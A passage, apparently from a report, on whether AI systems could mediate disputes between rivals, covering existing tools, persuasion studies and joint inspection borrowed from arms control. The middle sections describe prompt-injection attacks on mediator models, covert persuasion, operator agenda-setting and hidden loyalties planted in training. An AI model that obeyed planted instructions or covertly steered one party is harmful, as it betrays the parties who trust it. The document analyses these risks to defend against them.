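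Bland and Ross (2008), in *Relational Barriers*, say that people tend to devalue a compromise once it is offered, whoever offers it, and more so if an adversary does. Drawing on their work in Northern Ireland and with Israelis and Palestinians, they add that a weaker party that feels humiliated may respond coolly to trades proposed by a powerful third party, even when the terms would improve its position. An AI mediator might cause less resentment because it has no military power, unless the weaker party saw it as a product of the powerful state where its maker is based.

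They also describe a problem for any neutral mediator. People in a conflict tend to think they see it as it really is, so they expect an objective outsider to agree with them. When the outsider doesn't, they conclude it is biased against them. Each side could sincerely accuse an even-handed machine of favouring the other. The two sides would have some protection if they tested the machine together before seeing any proposals about their own dispute.

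None of these experiments attributed a proposal to an AI, so it is unclear whether people would respond to an AI's proposal as they did to one from the unnamed analysts or to one from Gorbachev. A fairly simple experiment could test this directly by showing people on both sides of a real conflict the same terms, attributed to their own government, the opponent, a human mediator or an AI. Researchers could also vary the AI's country of origin and whether experts from both sides had approved it. Rivals would be most interested in how responses to the same AI differed with and without that approval.

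### Systems that people already use

The best-known diplomatic uses of AI help one party or its allies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington has built a Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator as part of a project called Strategic Headwinds. According to *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* (2025), the trade association IADS's summary of an article in *The Economist*, the project aims to support Western diplomats in talks on Ukraine. It draws on 374 past peace agreements, on how experts played negotiation games and on specialists' views on trade-offs. The simulator evaluates possible deals on territory, security, justice and economics, and the project includes AI "advisers" modelled on historical leaders. Tests showed that some AI systems were more likely to escalate than others, so a party would have reason to care which model its opponent's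 advisers or its mediator had chosen.

Russia's side uses AI too. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy and the head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund, told a Moscow conference that AI helps him prepare for peace talks with Ukraine. According to *У Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів з Україною*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, he asks it how to make an agreement reflect Russia's position more fully and how to argue Russia's concerns more convincingly. Dmitriev called it a very important tool but did not say which system he uses. The only evidence of its value is his own statement, made at an event that promotes AI.

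Tools like these may make each side's case stronger without bringing the two cases closer. They could also help a negotiator find a trade, but Dmitriev described asking for better arguments.

Online dispute resolution has a much longer record, mostly in small commercial disputes. eBay has handled tens of millions of disputes a year between buyers and sellers, most of them with software alone. Users report what went wrong, and the software offers standard remedies. Much of the system's success depends on eBay's power to refund a buyer and charge the seller, which a mediator between states would not have.

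The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of arbitration services, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone, so it does not have to question witnesses or calm people down. The AI drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it takes effect. Arbitration is usually private, so outsiders will find it hard to judge the AI's record.

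Mediator.ai, which dates from April 2026, comes closer to the mediators of game theory. It searches for the deal that the Nash bargaining solution would select. Rivals could easily examine that rule, but would find it harder to examine how a program turns what people say into the numbers the rule uses.

In one commercial dispute, both sides agreed to let an AI decide the settlement if they could not. *AI Mediation*, an article from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, describes how the mediator Myer Sankary handled the case, which concerned a terminated lease. The landlord wanted $550,000, and the other side would pay no more than $120,000. Sankary asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it suggested $275,000. Without revealing the figure, he asked the lawyers whether their clients would agree to accept it if the talks failed. They agreed, went back to bargaining, and settled at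 $270,000. They asked for ChatGPT's figure only after signing, and both sides remained satisfied.

The settlement came very close to the AI's figure, but this doesn't show that the AI had judged the dispute well. The parties could not see the figure, so its merits could not have persuaded them. Suppose both thought the figure was equally likely to be $200,000 or $350,000. A landlord who disliked risk would take a little less than the average of $275,000 to avoid the gamble, and a tenant who disliked risk would pay a little more, which leaves room for a deal. A random number between the same limits might have had the same effect. Sankary also knew the figure throughout and could have steered the parties towards it without meaning to.

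The following table shows who controls each of these systems, leaving out Mediator.ai:

| System | Who chose it | Whom it serves | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine-Russia simulator | CSIS | Western diplomats | The diplomats |
| Dmitriev's AI | Dmitriev | Russia | Russian officials |
| eBay's dispute software | eBay | Buyers, sellers and eBay | eBay |
| AI arbitrator for construction | Both parties | Both parties | A human arbitrator |
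| ChatGPT in the lease dispute | The mediator, with both sides' consent | Both sides | Nobody, if the talks had failed |

Opposing sides jointly chose an AI system in only two of these cases, both private business disputes rather than conflicts between governments or armies. In both, the AI's answer could become binding, so the AI served as an arbitrator or an arbitrator's assistant rather than a mediator. The parties also did not need to inspect the system as rivals would, because a construction firm can rely on the human reviewer and the association's reputation, and the parties to the lease could avoid ChatGPT's answer by settling.

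### The case for an assistant

In interviews, most professional mediators wanted AI to help them rather than replace them. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professionals in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, who averaged 13.6 years' experience in disputes such as divorces and workplace conflicts. Sixteen were interested in an AI that would support a session without taking it over. Ten wanted live notes or suggested questions, and eight wanted help drafting agreements, which one said could take seven hours.

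*AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, describes a workshop that CSIS and the Doha Forum held with more than 45 technology experts and mediators between warring parties. The mediators said that fragmented information and conflicts with many actors put them under the most pressure. AI could help with both, but participants worried about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. Atalan and colleagues conclude that AI should work under a mediator's control. They recommend tests designed for mediation and, as a first step, a narrow pilot of a tool for simulating scenarios.

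OKFN's *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026) announced an online course in September for staff of bodies such as the United Nations and the African Union. Miloš Strugar, a UN mediation adviser and one of the people behind it, said that resolving conflicts requires "superior human intelligence."

Mediators know the work but have an interest in keeping it, so their preference is weak evidence about what a machine could do. Their accounts of particular cases are more persuasive. One of Garcia Ayala and colleagues' interviewees described a session in which an AI suggested a settlement figure, the parties fixed on it, and progress stalled. Another thought a half-hour session with a couple had gone well until the husband wrote to say his wife was verbally abusive and they could not continue together. An AI that judged the session by its transcript would probably have made the same mistake,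 and the husband might not have written to a machine.

Other cases concern rules that a good mediator sometimes has to break. A divorce mediator described clients who had suffered domestic violence and knowingly gave up some of their legal claims to end the marriage quickly. A program that stopped every mediation with signs of abuse would deny these clients that choice, but one without such a rule could help an abuser pressure a victim into a bad deal. Garcia Ayala and colleagues also imagine an AI that displays each side's demands on a screen. If a lawyer makes an absurd demand as a tactic, it appears on the screen with the same standing as a sincere one.

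These AI designs are thought experiments that nobody has built or tested. They suggest that AI assistance would create new problems for mediators, who would have to supervise the AI, explain it to the parties and sometimes defend or contradict it. For example, a mediator who told the AI to ignore a lawyer's demand would be taking sides in front of everyone.

There is little evidence that AI assistance improves results. Hale and Gratch cite an earlier experiment in which human mediators got better outcomes when their behaviour was closer to what a language model would have advised. But the mediators had not received that advice, so the result may only reflect that skilled mediators already do what a model would recommend.

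### The case for a mediator

Supporters of a more independent AI can point to experiments in which it did part of the job better than people. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, which used a dispute over a jersey, the AI suggested trades far more often than novice human mediators and did more to reduce anger. This partly answers the common objection, repeated in the Harvard article, that AI is ill-equipped to deal with strong emotions. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, the AI judged people's priorities more accurately than professionals did.

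Both results need qualifying. Hale and Gratch did not tell sellers that they had been dealing with AI until the dispute was over. If the sellers had known, some might have reacted more like the wary Germans. The professionals in the other study were better at keeping people flexible, which may matter more in a negotiation than an accurate list of priorities.

An AI can also say things that a human mediator feels unable to say. A divorce mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues that people often overestimate their chances in court, but that she could not tell them so without seeming to take sides. She thought an AI could give them the odds. This would be valuable between states, since a government that overrates its army will reject terms it should accept. But the AI would need to be right about the odds, and the lease dispute shows that a figure can be stated confidently without any clear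 basis.

AI mediators are not necessarily impartial. A mediation firm quoted in the Harvard article claims that AI is less likely to decide on subjective grounds because it has no emotions or personal biases. But a language model can still flatter whoever it is talking to, and some models escalate more readily than others. Garcia Ayala and colleagues also note that the incentives of those who build and buy an AI may shape it. For instance, if the provider is paid for each agreement, the AI might push for a quick deal and favour whichever party can decide fastest.

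When two firms have a good mediator available, an AI that assists the mediator is currently safer than one that works independently. An experienced mediator can discard a bad suggestion before the firms see it, and the firms lose little if the AI turns out to be useless. Rivals that distrust every available mediator would still have to trust the person controlling the AI as much as if there were no AI, because that person can decide what information it receives and which of its proposals to pass on. An independent AI would remove that person, but also the check on its mistakes.

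None of the experiments described so far compares a human mediator, an AI mediator and a human with an AI assistant in the same dispute. Such a comparison would show how often the human catches bad proposals and blocks good ones. It would be most informative if the parties had real secrets and some of the human mediators had a reason to favour one side.

The divorce mediator who wanted an AI to quote the odds also imagined a compromise in which AI would run the sessions while she read the transcripts and stepped in only when something went wrong. This could work well for a couple dividing their property. Rival states would need to find a supervisor whom both trusted with their secrets. They might instead each appoint a supervisor who saw only their own side's caucuses, but then neither supervisor could tell whether the AI was treating the other side better.

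## How a mediator can be manipulated or captured

Supervisors who each saw half of a mediation could also miss deliberate interference. A party might manipulate the mediator through the text it submits. Whoever runs the system could change the mediator's instructions, and its maker could shape its judgment during training. The model may also have biases that nobody intended. Each party can still reject any proposal, but this limits the damage in only some of these cases.

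### Lies and planted instructions

A party can lie to a mediator about its interests. The seller of the printing press, for example, might exaggerate its costs, and the mediator would then do its job correctly but with a false figure. A well-designed rule can sometimes make honesty the better choice.

In a prompt injection attack, a party submits text that looks like ordinary input but is written to make a language model abandon its instructions. For example, a seller might hide a command in a delivery schedule that makes the mediator favour the seller instead of splitting the gains. Rules that reward honesty can't prevent this, because the mediator is no longer following them.

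Jairo Gudiño-Rosero tested such attacks in a doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using opinions that British participants had written for the Habermas Machine experiments. Seven small language models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, wrote group statements on 62 yes-or-no policy questions. Gudiño-Rosero then replaced one person's opinion with an attack and had the models write the statements again. A separate program classified each statement as for the policy, against it or ambiguous, and any change counted as a failure. The analysis covered about 35,500 pairs of statements in which the original statement matched the majority's view.

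Some attacks were instructions to ignore the task, while others falsely claimed that the task was finished and set a new one. Attacks in favour of a policy turned 79% of ambiguous statements and 58% of opposing ones into endorsements. Attacks against a policy turned 49% of ambiguous statements and 35% of supportive ones into rejections. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics. This suggests that the attacks worked more because the models mistook a participant's text for an instruction than because the text was persuasive.

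In nearly all the models, the attacks changed more statements when they served right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, than when they served left-wing parties favouring independence, such as the Scottish National Party and Sinn Féin. So if two rivals attacked a mediator with equal skill, one might gain more than the other.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the planted instructions. The experiment did not compare attacks with ordinary opinions, and in a group split two against two, a fifth person's ordinary opinion would also decide the majority. This is unlikely to explain all the reversals, since one opinion can reverse only a narrow majority. But the models were easiest to manipulate when opinion was balanced, and a mediation between two parties is evenly balanced by design.

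Gudiño-Rosero then tested a defence on Llama 3.1 8B, adding one layer at a time. A second model looked for attacks and deleted them. Another reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a few bullet points, which left less room for hidden commands. Finally, extra training taught the mediating model to count the positions before writing anything.

| Defence | Failures |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
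| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and simplified opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, simplified opinions and training to count | 20.2% |

The detector caught more than 99% of the attacks without deleting any genuine opinions, but failures fell by only about ten points. So most of the remaining failures must have had another cause, probably that the model was bad at working out what the majority thought. This would explain why learning to count helped most.

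The full defence changed the position of about 15% of statements even when nobody was attacking. The attacks it faced were also fairly simple and written in plain language. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector and learn to evade it. Joint vetting would make this easier, since each rival would have the right to examine the detector.

A short conventional program that chose the proposal from a form listing prices and dates would be harder to attack than a language model. A party could still target the language model that filled in the form from the conversation, so each side would want to check its own form.

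The right to reject a deal limits the harm from lies and from prompt injections that tilt the terms, because the victim can still refuse any deal that is worse than none. It doesn't protect against attacks that extract information, because the attacker can still use the information after the talks fail. The safest precaution is to prevent the copy of the model that talks to the seller from seeing the buyer's caucus. Only a separate process that never talks to either side would see both sides' caucuses.

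### How an operator can favour one side

An operator can favour one party without tricking the mediator, because it writes the mediator's instructions, stores the logs, decides when to install a new version and may control which issues come up and in what order. It can do this without any proposal looking unfair.

Suppose two states share a river. The upstream state wants to build a dam, and the downstream state needs water in summer. Each scores the possible treaties privately, with 0 for no treaty:

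| Treaty | Upstream's gain | Downstream's gain |
|---|---|---|
| A. High dam, small summer flow | 9 | 2 |
| B. High dam, small summer flow, cheap electricity for downstream | 8 | 3 |
| C. High dam, small summer flow, free electricity for downstream | 7 | 4 |
| D. Medium dam, guaranteed summer flow | 6 | 6 |
| E. Low dam, guaranteed summer flow | 3 | 9 |

An operator who favours the upstream state could have the mediator offer only treaties A, B and C. All three are better for both states than no treaty, but even the downstream state's favourite gives it 4 points and the upstream state 7. The downstream state would have chosen that treaty itself, and its officials would probably defend it at home. They would have no way of knowing that the mediator had left out treaty D, which would have given their state 6 points and created more value overall.

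The operator could get the same result by setting the agenda. If the talks covered the height of the dam and the price of electricity but left out guaranteed summer flows, nobody would discuss D or E. The operator could also include all five treaties and control only their order. Suppose the mediator presents them one at a time and stops when both states accept one. If each state accepts anything better than no treaty, starting with A gives the upstream state 9 points and the downstream state 2, while starting with E gives them 3 and 9. The downstream state could reject A in the hope of a better offer, but it would risk finding that there wasn't one.

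The right to reject a treaty guarantees each state only that it will do no worse than with no treaty. An operator who read both sides' caucuses could find terms that were barely acceptable to the downstream state, and so take nearly all of that state's gain from a treaty. If the downstream state then walked away, the operator would still know the worst terms it would accept and could pass that information on.

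A slight bias would be hard to detect from a mediator's deals, though a long run of lopsided ones would look suspicious. If a fair mediator were equally likely to give either side the larger share, the upstream state would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming out ahead ten times in a row. But if the operator favoured the upstream state just enough for it to come out ahead 60% of the time, it would take roughly 200 disputes to detect the bias reliably. Two states seldom have that many, and to count the results they would have to know what each deal was worth to both of them.

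The closest experimental evidence on hidden instructions comes from a study of shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most participants.

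| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people, after a warning and with "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

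The order of the books made little difference here, presumably because people could see several at once, but instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but the chatbot still produced twice the share expected by chance, and only 15% of those participants reported noticing any bias.

Participants could also reject the result by taking $1 instead of the book. People whom the chatbot had steered kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept their books fell by only about five percentage points. The option to refuse did little to undo the steering because most people saw nothing to object to.

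The small effect of the warning matters for rivals too, because UNCITRAL's notes let parties accept a mediator with a conflict of interest once they know about it, and knowing about a bias may not stop it from influencing them. However, a government would study a treaty for much longer than people study an e-book, and its advisers would look for tricks. The sponsored books were also a random selection, so the people who chose them may have lost nothing, whereas the downstream state in the example would lose water.

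### The maker's influence

The company that operates a model sometimes also made it, and so controls both its instructions and its training. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Users noticed because the claims were out of place. A slant that appeared only when they asked about South African politics would have been harder to notice. A mediator's slant would be hard to notice for the same reason, since all its conversations are about the dispute.

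Makers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, the makers teach it to hold conversations and behave as they want. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven models before and after post-training. The models read about invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft after it crossed the border, and chose which country had acted more justifiably.

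Before post-training, most of the models were close to neutral. Afterwards, six of the seven had moved in the direction associated with their maker's country or region. The three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese ones became more favourable. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its odds of siding with China went from about even to about 18 to 1.

The general pattern is less certain than the result for Qwen. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur about one time in eight. A test that also took into account the size of the shifts was statistically significant, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. All seven models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

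Other research finds that a developer's home country does not reliably predict its model's bias. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power between countries. The models treated countries unequally, but American and Chinese models leaned in the same direction. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses United Nations voting, cautions against inferring a model's geopolitical alignment from its developer's home country. A mediator from a neutral country could therefore still be biased, so rivals would have to test the model they intended to use.

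A government can also influence a model it does not own. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that state-controlled media can shape a model's answers by getting into its training data. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. Rivals who checked only who owned and ran a mediator would miss this influence.

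Someone with access to the training process could also give a model a hidden loyalty that affects its behaviour only in particular circumstances, which ordinary tests might never reproduce.

### Biases that appear only with real rivals

Some biases are easy to miss because they depend on which countries are involved. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models from the United States, Europe and China pairs of legal scenarios that were identical except that two countries had swapped roles. For example, Russia was the aggressor and Ukraine the victim in one version, and the reverse in the other. Another model compared the two answers for loaded wording, blame and three other kinds of unequal treatment, and scored each pair from 0 (no difference) to 15.

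Every model treated real rivals less equally than it treated fictional countries or countries at peace with each other, by an average of 0.50 to 2.11 points depending on the model. Unequal treatment was worse for some rivalries than others, averaging 5.33 points for China and Taiwan, 5.24 for Russia and Ukraine, and 2.89 for Ethiopia and Eritrea. In 22% of the pairs involving real rivals, one Qwen model rejected the scenario as false for one country but not the other. A mediator that did this would dismiss one side's account of an incident while accepting the same account from the other.

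Language models also give inconsistent answers for reasons unrelated to politics, so Abboud and colleagues measured how much the answers changed when they reworded only the opening sentence. Swapping two rival countries raised the score by 1.24 points more than the rewording did, compared with 0.57 points for the fictional and peaceful pairs. The bias is therefore real but moderate on average. Rivals who tested a mediator only on disputes between invented countries, perhaps to avoid revealing anything, would miss much of it. They would have to run at least some tests with their own names.

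The language of the conversation can also affect how far a model leans towards one side. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (complete agreement with the Ukrainian side) to 100 (complete agreement with the Russian side), the models averaged −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. They leaned towards Ukraine in every language.

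That lean may be justified, because the facts or the law can support one side more than the other. A gap of 25 points between languages is harder to justify when the statements mean the same thing. A mediator would probably hold each caucus in that party's own language. Ukrainian officials would then hear a more pro-Ukrainian assessment than Russian officials did, and each side might hold out for terms the other had no reason to expect to concede. Neither would notice, because neither could see the other's caucus. The mediator could instead make every assessment in one language and translate it, but the parties would have to agree on the language.

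These studies measured how models judge a conflict, but not whose interests their proposals would favour. A mediator that followed a fixed rule for dividing gains might propose fair terms even if its view of the war was biased. The bias would do more harm in private conversations, where the mediator might tell one side that its demands were unreasonable.

### Persuasion and pressure to accept

A right to reject bad deals protects a party only if it can recognize them. Suppose a state could expect to get 30% of a disputed resource by refusing to settle. If a mediator convinces it that it would get only 20%, it will accept an offer of 25%. The state was free to refuse and chose what it thought was best, but it ends up with less than it could have expected from refusing.

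AI is good at this kind of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people tried to change British participants' views on policy questions. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the questions, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved participants' views 4.6 points further than the debaters did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among participants who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

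Negotiators should be harder to persuade than people in an online experiment, because they know the subject and have instructions from their governments. But knowledge gave only limited protection in the experiment, where the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

Covert persuasion over a longer period looks much weaker. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot for everyday use, which 3,160 people used for three months. For the last eight weeks, some of them had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued about the policy moved support by 21 points.

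The covert version had little effect partly because it had few chances to argue. Four in ten participants never had a conversation that mentioned a basic income. A mediator would have plenty of chances, because the parties come to talk about the dispute. In a more comparable test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved their attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open argument about a basic income, and more than half of that change remained three weeks later.

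A mediator that is rewarded for agreements might pressure both parties to settle, even if nobody wanted it to favour either of them. The human mediators in Hale and Gratch's jersey dispute had this incentive, because they lost their bonus if the parties walked away. Under such pressure, both parties could accept a deal that leaves each worse off than no deal would.

Rivals could reduce this risk by limiting how the mediator communicates. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending them, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The AI normally wrote almost 300 words and sent them almost instantly. Both sides could easily check such a limit, but it would leave the mediator less room to explain a complicated proposal. Some risk would also remain, because the trained debaters were quite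 persuasive themselves.

Another option is to let the mediator select from clauses the parties have drafted but not write its own, as the software did with the short statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI that finds agreement among positions people have written from AI that writes the statement of agreement itself, and favours the former. A mediator restricted to selecting clauses could not add its own framing to the text, but it could still favour one side through its choices. It also could not suggest a trade that neither party had thought of, which is one of the main reasons to have a mediator.

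### Advisers that share the mediator's mistakes

A party that doubts the mediator's proposal might ask its own AI adviser to check it. This works well if the adviser and the mediator make different mistakes. Suppose the mediator makes a serious error in 10% of its proposals, and each side's adviser would miss such an error 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, an error gets past both advisers in only one proposal in a thousand. If all three systems run on the same model and share its blind spots, this could happen in as many as one proposal in ten.

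Copies of a model tend to misread the same clause or overestimate the same army because they were trained on the same text and went through the same post-training. This is true even if they have separate instructions and confidential files. If the mediator and a party's adviser are copies of a model that is biased against that party, the adviser may find the mediator's unfair proposal reasonable. The party can still reject the proposal, but its adviser won't recommend doing so.

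A shared model also makes attacks easier to prepare. A party with its own copy could try thousands of injections in private and use the most effective one in the talks. The planted text might also affect both advisers if they read it.

Using models from different companies helps, but probably less than the calculation for independent systems suggests. Chupilkin tested three models from competing companies, and they gave more pro-Russian answers for broadly the same languages and countries. The correlation between any two models' rankings of countries was between 0.59 and 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings. American and Chinese models also leaned the same way in *PowerBench*. A party could get a more independent check by having its own experts write down what they think a fair deal would be, and what the party would lose by refusing, before they see a figure from the mediator or any AI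 adviser.

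## How rivals could inspect a mediator together

The same experts could examine the mediator itself before the talks begin, together with the other side's experts. The two sides would have to agree on its task and on a measure of fairness, choose a model, test it, and freeze one version. They would then have to run that version where neither side could alter or read it, keep records for a later audit, and have a way to leave. Rivals do not seem to have done all of this with any AI mediator, but arms inspectors have tried most of these steps on a much simpler machine.

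### An instrument that two states built together

A state that promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead can't let foreign inspectors look inside it, and the inspectors can't just take the state's word for what is in the container. An instrument could measure the contents and report only whether they match what the state declared. According to *Information barriers and authentication*, the instrument must release no secret information, and the inspectors must be confident that its output is accurate. In arms control, the host cares most about the first requirement and the inspectors about the second, but each party to a mediation would care about both.

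In 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began developing such an instrument. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes how engineers from both countries agreed on one design and built a prototype in each country. A detector measured gamma radiation, and a small computer compared the readings with those expected from the declared material. It then showed a green or red light and deleted the readings. Inspectors would have had little reason to trust the light if the host had designed the device alone.

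The two countries tested it in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear power and Britain sent the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The instrument worked all four times. The inspectors also sealed doors and containers with glitter set in glue and photographed the random patterns, so they would notice if anyone replaced a seal.

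Other parts of the exercise went less well. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The hosts had too few staff, so some inspectors had the chance to take measurements unsupervised. The hosts also supplied all the equipment for the secure area, and nobody checked it for tampering during the exercise. Both teams still reported high confidence that they had met their obligations.

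A second exercise, in Britain in December 2010, tested what happens when the host puts secrecy first. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that the hosts provided no building plans and would not discuss how the container was made. The Norwegian inspectors left without fully understanding the site and could not work out a suitable inspection strategy. A company that let rivals question its model but told them nothing about its training would put them in a similar position.

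Neither exercise solved what the participants called the initialisation problem. Seals could show that the same object had passed through every stage, and the instrument could show that it contained the right kind of material, but nothing could show that it had been a real warhead to begin with. An AI mediator presents the same problem. Rivals can confirm that the model in the talks is the one they tested, but this doesn't help if that model was unfair.

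Whichever side handles the instrument last could alter it after the other's final check. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a way around this at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The two sides design the instrument together, and the host checks several identical copies. The inspectors then pick one at random for the inspection and take one or more others home to dismantle. If there are ten copies and the inspectors take four home, the host's best chance of cheating comes from altering two, which gives an 11% chance that an altered copy is used without the other being found. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the method can be cumbersome and expensive because both sides have to guard the copies throughout.

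Software makes part of this easier, because each side can hold an exact copy of the mediator. The parties could still randomly select the servers that run it. But MacArthur and colleagues also ruled out "black boxes", or parts that one side does not fully understand, and a neural network breaks that rule even if both sides have every number in it. Engineers can follow how the British and Norwegian instrument compares a reading with a threshold, but nobody can yet trace how the billions of numbers in a language model lead to a proposed price. The instrument also takes a narrow range of inputs, whereas a party can tell a mediator anything.

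Even the simple instrument took years of work. The two countries tested it on plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and improved its accuracy, but in 2015 they still described it as a research tool. They were also allies, and delegates at a UK-Norway Initiative workshop in December 2011 pointed out that a real inspection might be more hostile.

Inspection can still work when the parties are hostile. The 2015 report distinguishes trust, an expectation about another state's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. States that barely trust each other can have high confidence if they can detect cheating.

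### Agreeing on the task and on what counts as fair

Google researchers Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that a language model could replace the trusted third party in many private calculations. Their first example is two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their wealth. The two agree on a model, a prompt, the permitted inputs (whole numbers) and the permitted outputs ("first" or "second"). Shumailov and colleagues call this arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment. It requires that the model retain nothing between uses, that information follow a fixed and verifiable path, and that the model be capable and trustworthy. The researchers acknowledge that all three requirements are only partly achievable.

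The two firms with the printing press could agree on the same four things. If they limited the output to a month and a price, or "no deal", the model could not mention the buyer's spring order in an explanation. Software can already enforce such a limit. But the firms would get no explanation, and the model could not suggest any term besides the month and price.

The price can also reveal the other firm's limit. If both firms know that the rule is to split the gains evenly, a seller with a limit of £85,000 who is offered £97,500 can calculate that the buyer's limit is £110,000. If the mediator rounded the price to the nearest £10,000, it would propose £100,000, and the seller could infer only that the buyer's limit was between £105,000 and £125,000. But the split would then be uneven, with the seller gaining £15,000 and the buyer £10,000. Publishing the rule makes it easier to check the mediator,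 but sometimes also makes it easier to work out a rival's limit from the proposal. The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model avoids this problem partly by choosing between proposals at random.

Running the mediator repeatedly could also expose a firm's secrets. Suppose the mediator reveals only whether a deal is possible, and the seller knows that the buyer's limit lies within a range of £30,000. By claiming a different minimum each time, the seller could locate the limit to within £30 in ten runs. A program that stores nothing between runs can't count them, so the firms would need another way to prevent this. For example, the program could create a new encryption key for each session and delete it when the session ends, so that another run would require both firms to submit their information again.

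The rivals may take longer to agree on what counts as fair than on the format. A test based on equal division, for example, would fail a mediator that followed the Nash bargaining solution, which favours the side with less to lose from a war. Programmers can easily code either rule once each side has scored the possible deals, but a government may not want to score a holy site, even in secret.

### Whose model both sides would accept

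American and Chinese negotiators would probably each object to a model from the other's country. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' use of Chinese models a security risk and recommended barring those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that in October China had proposed its own controls, which would cover deploying restricted models overseas. A model from a third country might be easier to accept politically, but it could still favour one side.

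Anyone can download the numbers that make up an open-weight model, so both sides can examine identical copies at home for as long as they like. The draft Chinese controls also exempt technology that is already public. Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models in one independent ranking in early December 2026. If the United States insisted on the most capable open model, it might have to accept a Chinese one. But a mediator that only interviews people and fills in a form may not need the most capable model.

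Shumailov and colleagues point out that open weights also help attackers, because anyone can practice attacks on a private copy. And the rivals could not tell from the weights what the model was trained on or whether someone gave it a hidden loyalty. A closed model is harder to attack in private, but the rivals could not inspect its weights, and they could verify everything that was running only if its maker shared a lot of code.

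Rivals could also train a model together, agreeing on the data and the training program and checking each other's contributions for material that would teach the model a hidden preference. Training a large model from scratch would be expensive and seems to have no precedent between rivals. Starting with an open model and doing only the last stage of training together would be cheaper. Bladon and Bent found that the national leanings in their small models mostly appeared at that stage, so it may be the most useful stage to supervise. However, biases from the open model's original training data, including state media, could survive the joint training.

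Another option is to use two mediators, one acceptable to each side, and put forward only proposals that both endorse. If each wrongly blocked 20% of fair proposals, and their mistakes were independent, the pair would block 36%. Both would also need access to the caucuses, so two systems could leak instead of one. The larger problem is that each side would have a reason to nominate a mediator that favoured it. The two mediators would then become negotiating agents for their own sides, and neither would serve both.

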